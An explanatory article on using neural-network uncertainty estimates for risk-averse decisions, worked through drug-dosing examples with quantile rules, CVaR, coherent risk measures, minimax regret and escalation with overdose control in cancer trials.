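# Risk-averse decisions with neural networks: how uncertainty estimates should change the action, with drug dosing as the main case

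## Why a single predicted value is not enough to choose a dose

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs match recorded examples. Medical researchers train such networks to predict how high a drug's concentration in a patient's blood will climb, or how fast the body will remove the drug. To choose a dose, a doctor also has to consider how far off the prediction may be, and whether an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other. A decision is risk-averse if it gives up some average benefit to make very bad outcomes rarer or milder. Making that trade deliberately requires some measure of how uncertain the prediction is.

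The problem is most serious for drugs with a narrow therapeutic window, the range of concentrations high enough to work but too low to be toxic. *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics* (Xu, Ruan and Jiang, 2026) includes antiepileptic drugs, the transplant drug tacrolimus and the antibiotic vancomycin in this group. It reports that when two patients receive the same dose per kilogram, one can stay below the effective level while the other reaches a toxic one. Hospitals measure the concentration in the blood and correct the dose, but the first dose relies on a prediction. *Machine-learning prediction of pre-dose pharmacokinetics optimizes initial vancomycin dosing* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that for critically ill children on vancomycin, the first correction typically comes after two to three days, and kidney injury can develop before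 the first measurement is back.

### Two patients with the same prediction

Suppose a drug enters the bloodstream by continuous infusion. The body's clearance is the volume of blood that it frees of the drug each hour, in litres per hour (L/h). Drug enters at the infusion rate and leaves at a rate equal to clearance times concentration, so the concentration settles where the two are equal:

steady concentration = infusion rate / clearance

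The formula assumes that clearance stays the same when the dose changes, which is not true of every drug. Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* that a model can be accurate at the current dose but unreliable at a different one.

Suppose the therapeutic window is 10 to 20 mg/L, with a target of 15 mg/L. A network predicts a clearance of 5 L/h for both patient A and patient B. Each is a point prediction, a single value with no estimate of its error. Both patients therefore get the same infusion rate, 15 mg/L × 5 L/h = 75 mg/h.

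Unlike a single predicted value, a predictive distribution contains the model's probabilities for every possible outcome for one patient. Suppose the distributions for A and B are both log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of clearance follows a bell curve, and both have a median of 5 L/h. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so a typical error is roughly 10% for A and a factor of 1.5 for B.

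At 75 mg/h, the concentration exceeds 20 mg/L if clearance is below 75 / 20 = 3.75 L/h. The probability of this is Φ(ln(3.75 / 5) / s), where s is the spread and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Since ln(3.75 / 5) = −0.288, the 3.75 L/h threshold is 2.88 standard deviations below the centre for A, but only 0.72 below it for B. The chance of too little drug is the probability that clearance is above 7.5 L/h, which is calculated the same way.

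| At 75 mg/h | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted clearance | 5 L/h | 5 L/h |
| Central 95% range of clearance | 4.1 to 6.1 L/h | 2.3 to 11.0 L/h |
| Chance of a concentration below 10 mg/L | under 0.01% | 15.5% |
| Chance of 10 to 20 mg/L | 99.8% | 60.9% |
| Chance of more than 20 mg/L | 0.2% | 23.6% |
| Chance of more than 30 mg/L | practically none | 4.2% |

A sensible doctor would start the infusion for A and hesitate over B. The point prediction offers no reason to treat them differently.

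It is also not obvious which single value to report. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the mean, not the median, and the long upper tail of B's distribution pulls its mean up to 5.4 L/h. Dosing from the mean would raise B's infusion rate to 81 mg/h and the chance of exceeding 20 mg/L to 30%. For A, the mean and median are almost equal.

To choose a dose from these probabilities, the doctor needs a utility, a number for how good an outcome is given the action taken. Suppose a concentration inside the window scores 1, one below it 0, and one above it −5, on the view that poisoning is much worse than delayed treatment. If clearance were exactly 5 L/h, the infusion of 75 mg/h would score 1 for either patient. Its average score over each patient's predictive distribution is 0.99 for A and −0.57 for B. On this scale, B would do better with no drug, which scores 0. The −5 is a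 judgement about harm that no network can supply, but the doctor needs the predictive distribution to apply it.

*Development and evaluation of uncertainty quantifying machine learning models to predict piperacillin* (Verhaeghe, Dhaese and colleagues, 2022) describes a real patient similar to Patient B. The study used 752 measured concentrations of the antibiotic piperacillin, also given by continuous infusion, from 282 intensive-care patients in Ghent. The target window was about 91 to 160 mg/L. For one patient with a wound infection, a conventional pharmacological model predicted 161 mg/L, just over the limit, which on its own would suggest lowering the dose. The study's own model predicted 123.6 mg/L, with a 76.1% probability that the concentration was within the window, 13.4% that it was too low and 10.5% that it was too high. (The reported standard deviation, 27.4 mg/L, would give about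 79, 12 and 9%, but the difference is too small to matter here.) The laboratory measured 129.6 mg/L. One illustrative patient is little evidence of the model's accuracy, but the example shows a model providing the probabilities needed to choose a dose.

### How a network produces a spread

An ordinary network returns one output for each input, so the spread has to come from another source, such as differences between the predictions of several networks. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and the same data end up with different weights and somewhat different predictions. An ensemble is a set of such networks. Suppose five of them predict clearances of 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.7 L/h for patient A, and 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 6.3 and 8.3 L/h for patient B. The median prediction is 5.0 L/h for both patients, but the standard deviation of the predictions' natural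 logarithms is 0.10 for patient A and 0.39 for patient B.

A Bayesian neural network reaches a similar result from probability theory. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights θ before any data, and uses the training data D to update it:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over an unknown quantity given the data. Each draw of weights from the posterior gives one prediction for the patient. Many such predictions, combined with the variation in outcomes that each draw allows, form the predictive distribution. Clearance can have a posterior too. Xu and colleagues describe hospital dosing software as combining what is typical of a population with one measured concentration to produce an estimate for the individual.

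Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with many weights, so practitioners approximate it. Dropout sampling does this with little computation. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. If it stays on at prediction time, a hundred runs on the same patient give slightly different predictions, and their spread is an estimate of the uncertainty.

Other networks learn the spread directly. Some output a mean and a variance, like one of the models compared in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*. Others learn quantiles, the values below which a chosen share of outcomes falls. To learn the 90% quantile, training penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The average penalty is then smallest at the value that nine in ten outcomes do not exceed.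 The 10% and 90% quantiles are 4.4 and 5.7 L/h for patient A, and 3.0 and 8.3 L/h for patient B. Verhaeghe and colleagues trained one model to predict the median and two others to predict a low and a high quantile, then used the gap between those two quantiles to set the width of a bell curve. Their models were boosted decision trees, and they judged that they had too little data for a neural network's uncertainty estimates to be useful, but the method works with any model that can learn quantiles.

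In *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) found no method that the field accepts as standard. Researchers usually compare new methods with ensembles, which require training and storing several networks. Bayesian neural networks also need a lot of computation, and their results depend on the choice of prior. Dropout did poorly in one comparison that the review cites. The methods also measure different kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement between networks reflects a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce, while a predicted variance reflects variation between outcomes that would remain.

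### Average errors and classifier scores

Most dosing studies report a measure of error, usually one figure for the whole group of patients. The deep network *Nephrocast-V* predicts the lowest vancomycin concentration between doses, for which the recommended range in most patients is 10 to 15 mg/L. Xu and colleagues list its mean absolute error as 3.15 mg/L. A prediction in the middle of the range is only 2.5 mg/L from either edge. The average error shows that many patients with such a prediction must have concentrations outside the range, but not which patients.

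In the vancomycin study in children, Chen and colleagues trained ten algorithms, several of them neural networks, to predict a child's clearance before the first dose. The best, again a form of boosted trees, had a mean absolute error of 0.38 L/h, but this error ranged from 0.05 L/h in the youngest infants to 0.81 L/h in children of ten and over. Body size explains much of this range but not all of it, since the model accounted for 80% of the variation in clearance among children aged four to nine and only 46% among those aged one to three. A doctor who assumed a typical error of 0.38 L/h for every child would greatly overestimate the error for a newborn and underestimate it for a teenager.

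The article's headline result is that 81.8% of clearance predictions fell within 30% of the reference value, but a 30% error can lead to a dose that puts a child outside the recommended exposure range. For vancomycin, that range is 400 to 600 mg·h/L per day. The daily dose is the target exposure times clearance (the article prints a division, but only the product has the units of a dose). With a target of 500, any clearance error above 20% puts the child's exposure outside the range. The best model stayed within 20% for 60.0% of the test children, and the plain neural network for 48.5%. These shares are approximate because the reference clearances were themselves estimates from a pharmacological model, not direct measurements. No child's prediction came with its own interval to show whether it was doubtful.

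Verhaeghe and colleagues tested what is lost when every patient's prediction gets the same uncertainty range. They compared their boosted trees with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that in their set-up gave nearly the same standard deviation to every patient. Among Ghent patients with an earlier measurement, that standard deviation averaged 28.9 mg/L. The trees' standard deviation averaged 18.0 mg/L and differed widely between patients, and their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies much better. Verhaeghe and colleagues concluded that the uniform estimate had "no real clinical value". The Gaussian process also used fewer facts about each patient, which may explain part of the difference, but a uniform range still has to be wide enough for the hard cases, which makes it too wide for the easy ones.

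A classifier could give each patient a probability of being "below", "within" or "above" the window, but Fakour and colleagues give several reasons not to read these probabilities as a measure of confidence. They come from the softmax function, which converts the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Training is random, so a second network may give the same patient a different score. If ten networks all return 0.3 for a class, that figure is well established, but a single network's output doesn't show whether others would agree. The scores must also sum to 1 over the classes the network has learned, even when none of them fits. A network that has learned only cats and dogs may therefore give one of those classes 0.85 for a photograph of a cactus. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) also observe that models tend to be confident on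 data unlike their training data, a weakness that better methods reduce but do not eliminate. Fakour and colleagues do report evidence that softmax scores pick out unfamiliar cases reasonably well in deep networks with complex inputs and little inherent noise, but patients' responses to drugs are not low in noise.

Even if the scores were perfect, the three classes would describe the outcome at only one infusion rate. They do not distinguish 21 mg/L from 40 mg/L, or show what would happen at 60 mg/h instead of 75 mg/h. A distribution over clearance does both, because the doctor can put any rate into the formula and calculate how likely each concentration is.

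### Matching the uncertainty to the decision

Fakour and colleagues conclude from the literature that the form and content of an uncertainty estimate should suit the decision it supports and the needs and limits of the person deciding. They add that describing uncertainty in words may not be enough for that person, especially when safety is at stake. They name drug dosage and reinforcement learning as examples of decisions that uncertainty estimates could change, but develop neither example. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a rule for successive actions from the results of earlier ones. They also mention two theories for deciding under uncertainty, neither of which they found used in the work they reviewed. The theory of three-way decisions adds deferral to the options of accepting and rejecting, and info-gap theory is a method for finding the action that tolerates the largest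 error in the model.

The general claim is hard to dispute but gives little guidance until it is applied to a particular case. For patient B, a median of 5 L/h, a range of 2.3 to 11.0 L/h and a 24% chance of overdose at 75 mg/h are all correct, but only the chance of overdose bears directly on whether 75 mg/h is an acceptable rate.

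## What it means to be risk-averse

Whether patient B's 24% chance of overdose is acceptable depends on how much harm an overdose does, how much harm too little drug does, and whether the doctor cares about anything beyond the average result. If an overdose does more harm than too little drug, that alone can make the best dose much lower, so a low dose doesn't prove risk aversion. Risk-averse rules differ in which bad outcomes they count and how heavily they weight them.

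### Unequal costs move the dose

Each patient's ideal infusion rate D, which is 15 mg/L times the clearance, is as uncertain as the clearance. Suppose that the loss, the negative of utility, grows in proportion to the error, and that each mg/h too much costs nine times as much as each mg/h too little. For a chosen rate d:

loss = 9 × (d − D) if d is above D, and D − d if d is below D

A risk-neutral doctor chooses the rate with the smallest average loss. Raising the rate by 1 mg/h adds 9 to the loss if the rate is already too high, and saves 1 if it is still too low. At the best rate the two effects cancel:

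9 × P(D < d) = 1 × P(D > d), so P(D < d) = 1/10

The best rate is therefore the 10th percentile of the distribution of the ideal rate. In general, if overdosing is k times as bad per unit as underdosing, the best rate is the 1/(1 + k) quantile of that distribution.

| Cost of 1 mg/h too much, relative to 1 mg/h too little | Best percentile | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75th | 80 mg/h | 98 mg/h |
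| 1 | 50th | 75 mg/h | 75 mg/h |
| 3 | 25th | 70 mg/h | 57 mg/h |
| 9 | 10th | 66 mg/h | 45 mg/h |
| 19 | 5th | 64 mg/h | 39 mg/h |

The point prediction gives 75 mg/h for both patients, however heavily each kind of error is penalized. When overdosing is penalized nine times as heavily as underdosing, moving B from 75 to 45 mg/h cuts the average loss from 101 to 44. It also cuts the chance of exceeding 20 mg/L from 23.6% to 2.3%, but raises the chance of staying below 10 mg/L from 15.5% to 60%. Most patients like B would get too little drug at first, and the doctor would accept that because overdoses are considered so much worse. The cruder scores used earlier (1 inside the window, 0 below it, −5 above it) give similar rates, 69 mg/h for A and 47 for B. None of these calculations is risk-averse, because each chooses the rate with the best average result.

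In expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, a person can assign any number, called a utility, to each outcome and then chooses the action with the highest average utility. Utility need not fall in proportion to harm. Suppose one treatment harms 10% of patients by 10 units, and another harms 2% by 50 units. Both do 1 unit of harm on average. A person who counts harm by its square gets 0.10 × 10² = 10 for the first treatment and 0.02 × 50² = 50 for the second, and so prefers the first. Economists call this person risk-averse, because squaring makes more variable harm count as worse even when the average harm is the same. The person is still risk-neutral about utility, because they consider only its average. Risk aversion in the stricter sense means accepting a lower average utility to reduce risk.

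Choosing the action with the best expected value is easiest to defend when the same decision recurs many times. Ruszczyński and Shapiro note that the law of large numbers then makes that action the best one on average, but that the first few results may still be very bad. An investor who loses everything early doesn't benefit from a good long-run average. A hospital that doses thousands of people can expect its overall results to be close to the average, but patient B gets only one first dose.

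### A penalty on spread

The simplest risk-averse rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average:

score = mean utility − k × standard deviation of utility

For a risk score, where lower is better, the penalty is added instead. *ECG-WM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to choose between drugs. Its neural network simulates how a patient's electrocardiogram, the electrical trace of the heartbeat, might look after each candidate drug. The simulation is random, so it yields many possible traces per drug. A second network scores each trace for signs of disease. The drug's risk score is the mean of those scores plus a chosen constant times their standard deviation. If two drugs have the same mean, the one with the more predictable effect gets the lower risk score.

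This rule penalises good surprises as well as bad ones, because both increase the standard deviation. Suppose treatment X gives every patient one extra month of life, while treatment Y gives 90% of patients two months and the other 10% twelve months. Y has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. With k = 1, X scores 1 − 0 = 1 and Y scores 3 − 3 = 0, so the rule selects X, although every patient would live longer on Y. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, raises the same problem for rules that penalise variance, which can rank an option as less risky even when its outcomes are certain to be worse. The tutorial slides *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* also list the penalty on upside as a defect.

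One fix is to count only deviations below the mean. *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization* (Ruszczyński, 2014) lists one such measure, the semideviation, as an alternative to variance. In its simplest form, it is the average shortfall below the mean. For Y this is 0.9 months, because 90% of patients fall one month short of the three-month mean. Y's score becomes 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, which makes Y the preferred option.

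### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Another approach looks directly at the bad end of the distribution. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, define the value at risk of an action a for a patient with features x as

VaR(a; x) = the α-quantile of u(a, Y), given x

where u is the utility, Y the unknown outcome and α a chosen tolerance such as 5%. The patient's utility reaches at least this value with probability 1 − α, and a doctor following the rule chooses the action with the highest value. For losses the definition is a mirror image: the 95% value at risk is the lowest amount that the loss stays within 95% of the time.

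If two doses each harm 4% of patients, one by 10 units and the other by 100, the 95% value at risk is zero for both, because 96% of patients on each dose suffer no harm. This measure therefore cannot distinguish a mild side effect from a catastrophic one when both fall in the worst 5% of outcomes. If the share harmed rose from 4% to 6%, the two values would jump from zero to 10 and 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, object both that value at risk ignores anything past the threshold and that it can jump suddenly.

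Another weakness of value at risk is that, used alone, it gives a doctor no reason to treat patient B. With the scores 1, 0 and −5, every infusion rate up to about 52 mg/h keeps the chance of overdose below 5%, but no rate puts B inside the window with 95% probability. The 5% value at risk is therefore 0 for all those rates, including no infusion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over a fixed share of the worst cases, here 5%. For the milder dose, the worst 5% of patients are the 4% who suffer harm and another 1% who do not, so the CVaR is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 8. For the severe dose it is 80. Averaging over only the patients who suffer harm would give 10 and 100, which are the means for the worst 4%. The distinction matters whenever a single value of harm has nonzero probability, as is always the case with a finite number of simulated outcomes.

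Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids having to locate the worst cases first. For a loss X and confidence level α, such as 0.95:

CVaR = minimum over C of { C + E[max(0, X − C)] / (1 − α) }

Here C is a trial threshold, and E is the average over the distribution. For the milder dose, C = 0 gives 0 + (0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 8, C = 5 gives 5 + (0.04 × 5) / 0.05 = 9, and C = 10 gives 10, so the minimum is 8. The threshold that gives the minimum is the value at risk.

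The formula suits neural networks because it needs only samples. Each member of an ensemble, or each dropout run, gives one draw of the patient's clearance, and an average over the draws replaces E. To choose a dose, a program minimises over the dose and C together, which is easy if the loss is convex in the dose, as the nine-to-one loss is. But the estimate is poor when there are few draws. With a hundred runs, the worst 5% is five runs. With an ensemble of five networks, it is less than one network, so CVaR is just the highest loss that any of the five predicts.

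Under the nine-to-one loss, the dose that minimises the 95% CVaR is 61 mg/h for patient A and 39 mg/h for patient B, while a risk-neutral doctor would give 66 and 45. For B, the lower dose raises the average loss from 43.6 to 45.2 and reduces the average over the worst 5% of cases from about 144 to about 137. This is risk aversion in the strict sense, though the protection is modest here. Minimising CVaR does not simply push the dose towards zero, because at 39 mg/h, nine-tenths of B's worst cases are ones in which B turns out to need far more drug.

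Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising variance, value at risk or CVaR selects the same investments if losses follow a bell curve and the required average return is binding. Losses in dosing rarely follow a bell curve, because clearance is skewed and overdosing and underdosing do different amounts of harm.

### Coherent measures of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Writing R(X) for the risk of a loss X, they are:

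- **Subadditivity:** R(X + X′) ≤ R(X) + R(X′). Two losses together carry no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.
- **Scaling:** R(λX) = λR(X) for any positive λ. Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Monotonicity:** R(X) ≤ R(X′) if X never exceeds X′.
- **Translation:** R(X + C) = R(X) + C. A certain extra loss C adds exactly C.

CVaR has all four properties, but value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose a patient takes two drugs, each of which independently causes 10 units of harm in 4% of patients. Each drug has a 95% value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, which is more than 5%, so the value at risk of the pair is 10. A hospital that approved each drug because its value at risk was zero would miss the risk of the combination. The CVaR is 8 for each drug and 10.3 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 16.

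The standard-deviation penalty is not monotone, as we saw with treatments X and Y. Scaling is the most disputable of the four properties, and Rockafellar reports a suggestion to replace both scaling and subadditivity with convexity. Convexity requires only that a weighted average of two losses be no riskier than the same weighted average of their risks.

Coherence is still a weak requirement, since both the plain average, which involves no aversion to risk, and the single worst case satisfy it. CVaR ignores how patients outside the worst 5% fare. For the same reason, investors often maximise the average return subject to a limit on CVaR instead of minimising CVaR alone.

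### Minimax regret

All the rules so far assume a probability for each outcome. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, studies doctors who lack them because trials tested too few doses. Cancer trials often compare no drug with the highest tolerable dose and try nothing in between. A Bayesian would fill the gap with a prior, but Manski objects that there is no consensus on which prior to use and that the choice can decide the dose. He prefers minimax regret. The regret of an action is the amount by which it falls short of the best action available, given the true state of the world. The rule selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

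minimise over c: the maximum over s of [ best achievable f(d, s) − f(c, s) ]

where f(c, s) is the welfare from action c in state s, and d ranges over all the actions.

In Manski's worked example, a trial has tested dose 0 and dose 2 but not dose 1. A patient with neither disease nor side effects has welfare 1, one with side effects alone has 0.75, one with disease alone has 0.25, and one with both has 0. Average welfare in the trial data is 0.4375 for dose 0 and 0.6458 for dose 2. Manski assumes only that a higher dose never makes the disease more likely or side effects less likely, so average welfare at dose 1 must lie between 0.2708 and 0.8125.

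Dose 2 could fall short by at most 0.8125 − 0.6458 = 0.167, whereas dose 1 could fall short by 0.6458 − 0.2708 = 0.375, so the rule selects dose 2. If dose 2 also carries a treatment cost of 0.30, its net welfare drops to 0.3458. Dose 0 could then fall short by 0.375 and dose 1 by only 0.167, so a doctor minimising regret prescribes dose 1, which nobody has tested. The max-min rule, which chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome within a given set, would leave the patient untreated, which is why Manski calls it ultra-pessimistic. In the invented population behind his figures, dose 1 is actually worth 0.542, about 0.10 more than no treatment.

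Regret also gives a simple rule for acting on an unreliable probability. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a choice between two treatments, one of which is better only if the probability of illness exceeds a threshold. If the clinician knows only an interval for that probability, the minimax-regret rule is to compare the interval's midpoint with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the networks in an ensemble give probabilities from 5% to 45%. The midpoint is 25%, so the clinician treats for the illness. The maximum regret is 0.15 from treating and 0.25 from not treating. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) evaluates a prediction method by the maximum regret of the resulting treatment choices, not by its accuracy.

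A health authority, unlike a doctor with one patient, can split patients between treatments. In Manski's example without treatment costs, giving 31% of patients dose 1 and the rest dose 2 lowers the maximum regret from 0.167 to about 0.12. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that giving everyone the same treatment rules out one kind of error but exposes the whole population to the other.

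Minimax regret depends only on the extremes of the range, so a dose-1 welfare of 0.8125 affects the choice just as much however improbable it is. A doctor with a well-tested predictive distribution would have to ignore the probabilities in it to use this rule. Manski's examples also treat the dose as a single choice, without the corrections that later measurements allow.

### The double-counting objection

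A defender of expected utility can argue that none of these additions is needed. The argument runs as follows.

1. A correct utility assigns each outcome a number that reflects everything good or bad about it, including how terrible a severe harm is.
2. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms of consistency, there is a scale of utility on which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average.
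3. On that scale, the person's dislike of risk is already present. Someone who prefers five certain years of life to an even chance of twelve years or none has a utility for five years that is more than halfway from none to twelve.
4. A risk measure applied to that utility lowers the value of a risky action a second time, for the same possible harm.
5. So the risk measure makes the person choose actions that, by their own standards, are worse.

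In the dosing example, applying CVaR to the nine-to-one loss lowered patient B's rate from 45 to 39 mg/h. A risk-neutral doctor would choose 39 mg/h if overdosing were 19 times as bad as underdosing. For patient A, CVaR gives a rate of 61 mg/h, which corresponds to a ratio of about 49. A doctor who used CVaR but believed the ratio was nine would be acting on ratios she rejects, and on a different one for each patient.

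The second premise is open to challenge. One of its axioms, independence, requires that a person who prefers treatment X to treatment Y not reverse that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2015) points to an alternative, Menahem Yaari's dual utility theory, which rests on a different axiom. In Yaari's theory, outcomes keep their plain values, and caution comes from giving more weight to the worst ones. CVaR is a special case that gives equal weight to the worst 5% and none to the rest. *Spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi, 2002) shows how to translate an investor's risk aversion into a weighting of this kind and back. On this view, a curved utility and a risk measure are two ways of expressing the same attitude. The objection therefore holds against using both for the same caution,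 but not against applying CVaR to a plain measure of harm.

Other replies accept the theory but question whether anyone can apply it, because utilities are hard to elicit. Manski observes that trials record disease and side effects but not how much they matter to patients, and that economists usually estimate this by asking other people about hypothetical choices. Errors in these estimates matter most when the prediction is uncertain. If the true score for an overdose could be anywhere from −3 to −10, the best rate for patient A stays between 68 and 69 mg/h, but the best rate for patient B ranges from 41 to 51 mg/h. Extra caution may therefore seem a reasonable substitute for an exact score. Rockafellar and Royset accept that people may be unable or unwilling to model some consequences, but warn against using risk aversion in place of modelling them. If the utility omits kidney damage, it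 is better to add it than to compensate with extra caution.

A stronger reply is that a risk measure can account for doubt about the network's probabilities, which a correct utility does not include, so nothing is counted twice. Rockafellar shows that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure equals the worst average over some set of alternative probability distributions. For the 95% CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the model does. In the example where 4% of patients are harmed by 10 units, the worst such distribution raises the 4% to 80%, which gives an average harm of 0.80 × 10 = 8, the same as the CVaR. A risk-neutral doctor who distrusts the network's probabilities to that degree will therefore act the same way as one who trusts them and minimises CVaR. But the factor of 20 comes from the choice of 5%,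 not from evidence about the network's errors, and it may be far too large or too small.

Hospitals and regulators have another reason to be risk-averse. They can set a limit on harm and check it without knowing any patient's utility, as cancer dose-finding trials do when they cap the estimated probability of an overdose. The limit binds doctors whatever trade-off they think is right. It protects people against poor judgement and self-interest, so it need not match anyone's preferences over outcomes. Such limits usually count only how often harm occurs, so they treat a slight overdose and a lethal one the same, a defect they share with value at risk.

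### Whose attitude to risk should count

Someone has to set a constant in each formula: the cost ratio, the multiplier on the standard deviation, or the 5% in CVaR. A developer who hard-codes this constant decides how much benefit every future patient gives up for safety. The patient bears the harm from both an overdose and an untreated infection, which is a strong reason to set the constant according to the patient's values.

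Those values need not favour a lower dose. Someone with a life-threatening infection may regard undertreatment as three times as bad as overdosing by the same amount. The quantile rule then gives patient B 98 mg/h, more than twice the rate at a cost ratio of nine. A doctor may fear blame for a visible overdose more than for an infection that might have worsened anyway, and this caution would lower the dose at the patient's expense.

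Manski's model gives each patient a separate welfare function, but the calculation uses the average over patients with the same recorded features. Using the average is often the only feasible option, because many intensive-care patients are unconscious and infants cannot state a preference. Where patients can answer, a doctor can ask how they compare the two kinds of harm. If the doctor asks them to choose between gambles, their answers reflect both their view of the harm and their attitude to risk, so adding a risk measure would count the caution twice. If the doctor instead asks how many healthy years are worth ten years with damaged kidneys, the question involves no gamble, so the attitude to risk still has to be settled.

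## Choosing a dose by the probability of overdose

In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks published escalation with overdose control, a dosing rule for cancer trials. It sets the next patient's dose so that the probability of an overdose equals a number chosen in advance. The original model has two parameters, but the rule requires only a posterior for the highest safe dose, which a neural network could supply instead.

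### How the rule works

A phase I cancer trial is usually the first test of a drug in people, typically patients who have exhausted the standard treatments. Investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, have a side effect too severe to accept. They assume higher doses work better, so they want to treat patients close to the MTD without giving many of them a higher dose.

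Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, set out the 1998 method. The probability of a severe reaction at dose x follows a logistic curve:

P(severe reaction at x) = exp(β₀ + β₁x) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁x))

The slope β₁ is positive, so the risk rises with the dose. Setting this probability equal to the target share θ and solving for x gives the MTD:

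MTD = (ln(θ / (1 − θ)) − β₀) / β₁

Few doctors have a view about β₀ and β₁, so the method describes the curve by the MTD and the risk of a severe reaction at the lowest dose. Before the trial, the method assumes that the MTD is equally likely to be anywhere in the planned range of doses, and that the risk at the lowest dose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to θ.

1. The first patient receives the lowest dose. If that patient has a severe reaction, the investigators stop and reconsider the range.
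2. After each patient, Bayes' rule combines the prior with all the doses and reactions so far to give a new posterior for the MTD.
3. The next patient receives the dose x at which P(MTD ≤ x | data) = α. The number α, called the feasibility bound, is often 0.25, in which case the dose is the 25th percentile of the posterior.
4. After the last patient, the investigators estimate the MTD, for example by the posterior's mean or median.

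Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, simulated a trial of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil with θ = 1/3 and α = 0.25. The doses ranged from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface, and the true MTD was 300. The first patient received 140 and had no severe reaction. This lowered the estimated risk at the lowest dose but left the distribution of the MTD flat, so the second dose was a quarter of the way up the range, at 140 + 0.25 × 285 = 211. The next patients had no reactions either, and the doses rose to 243, 261 and 276, and eventually to 336 for patient 11, who had a severe reaction. Patient 12 received 320. The simulated trial was unlucky, as 17 of the 40 patients had severe reactions, and the last patient received only 214.

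To isolate the effect of uncertainty, suppose the posterior for the MTD is log-normal with its median fixed at 100 mg. The dose is then 100 × exp(z × s), where s is the standard deviation of the log MTD and z is the standard normal quantile for the chosen bound on the probability of overdose (−0.674 for a bound of 0.25).

| Spread of the posterior (s) | Bound 0.10 | Bound 0.25 | Bound 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
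| 0.5 | 53 mg | 71 mg | 100 mg |
| 0.2 | 77 mg | 87 mg | 100 mg |

With a bound of 0.25 on the probability of overdose, the dose rises from 71 to 87 mg as the trial collects data, even though the best guess stays at 100 mg. With a bound of 0.50, the dose is the median, however wide the spread.

Older designs do not use uncertainty in this way. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional 3+3 design, which treats patients in threes and raises the dose until at least two of six have severe reactions. The next trial uses the dose just below that one. The continual reassessment method fits a curve and picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, as *GUIP1* (Dinart, Fraisse and colleagues, 2020) explains. Overdose control adds a limit on the probability of exceeding the MTD.

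The bound of 0.25 limits the probability that the dose exceeds the MTD. The next patient's chance of a severe reaction is a separate quantity, which equals θ, or a third in the example, when the dose is exactly the MTD. Investigators choose θ and the bound α separately. They set θ according to how serious the reaction is. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) cites trials with targets from 0.1 to 0.33, with low values for life-threatening reactions. The bound α determines how far uncertainty about the MTD lowers the dose.

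Wheeler points out that the bound also implies how much worse it is to overdose than to underdose. By the quantile rule, a bound of 0.25 suits a risk-neutral doctor who considers each unit above the MTD three times as bad as each unit below it.

### Raising the bound during a trial

A fixed bound of 0.25 keeps doses below the median estimate of the MTD for as long as any uncertainty remains. At the end of the trial, this estimate may be well above any dose a patient has received. Several trials have therefore started with a low bound and raised it to 0.50 as data came in.

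Wheeler found that this practice can raise the dose straight after a severe reaction. With a fixed bound this never happens, because the reaction shifts the whole posterior towards lower doses. If the bound rises at the same time, the higher percentile can outweigh the shift. Suppose the posterior has a median of 100 mg and a spread of 0.2, so that a bound of 0.25 gives a dose of 87.4 mg. The patient has a severe reaction, which lowers the median to 98 mg. At the old bound the next dose would be 85.6 mg, but if the bound has risen to 0.30, the next patient gets 88.2 mg, which is more than the dose that caused the reaction.

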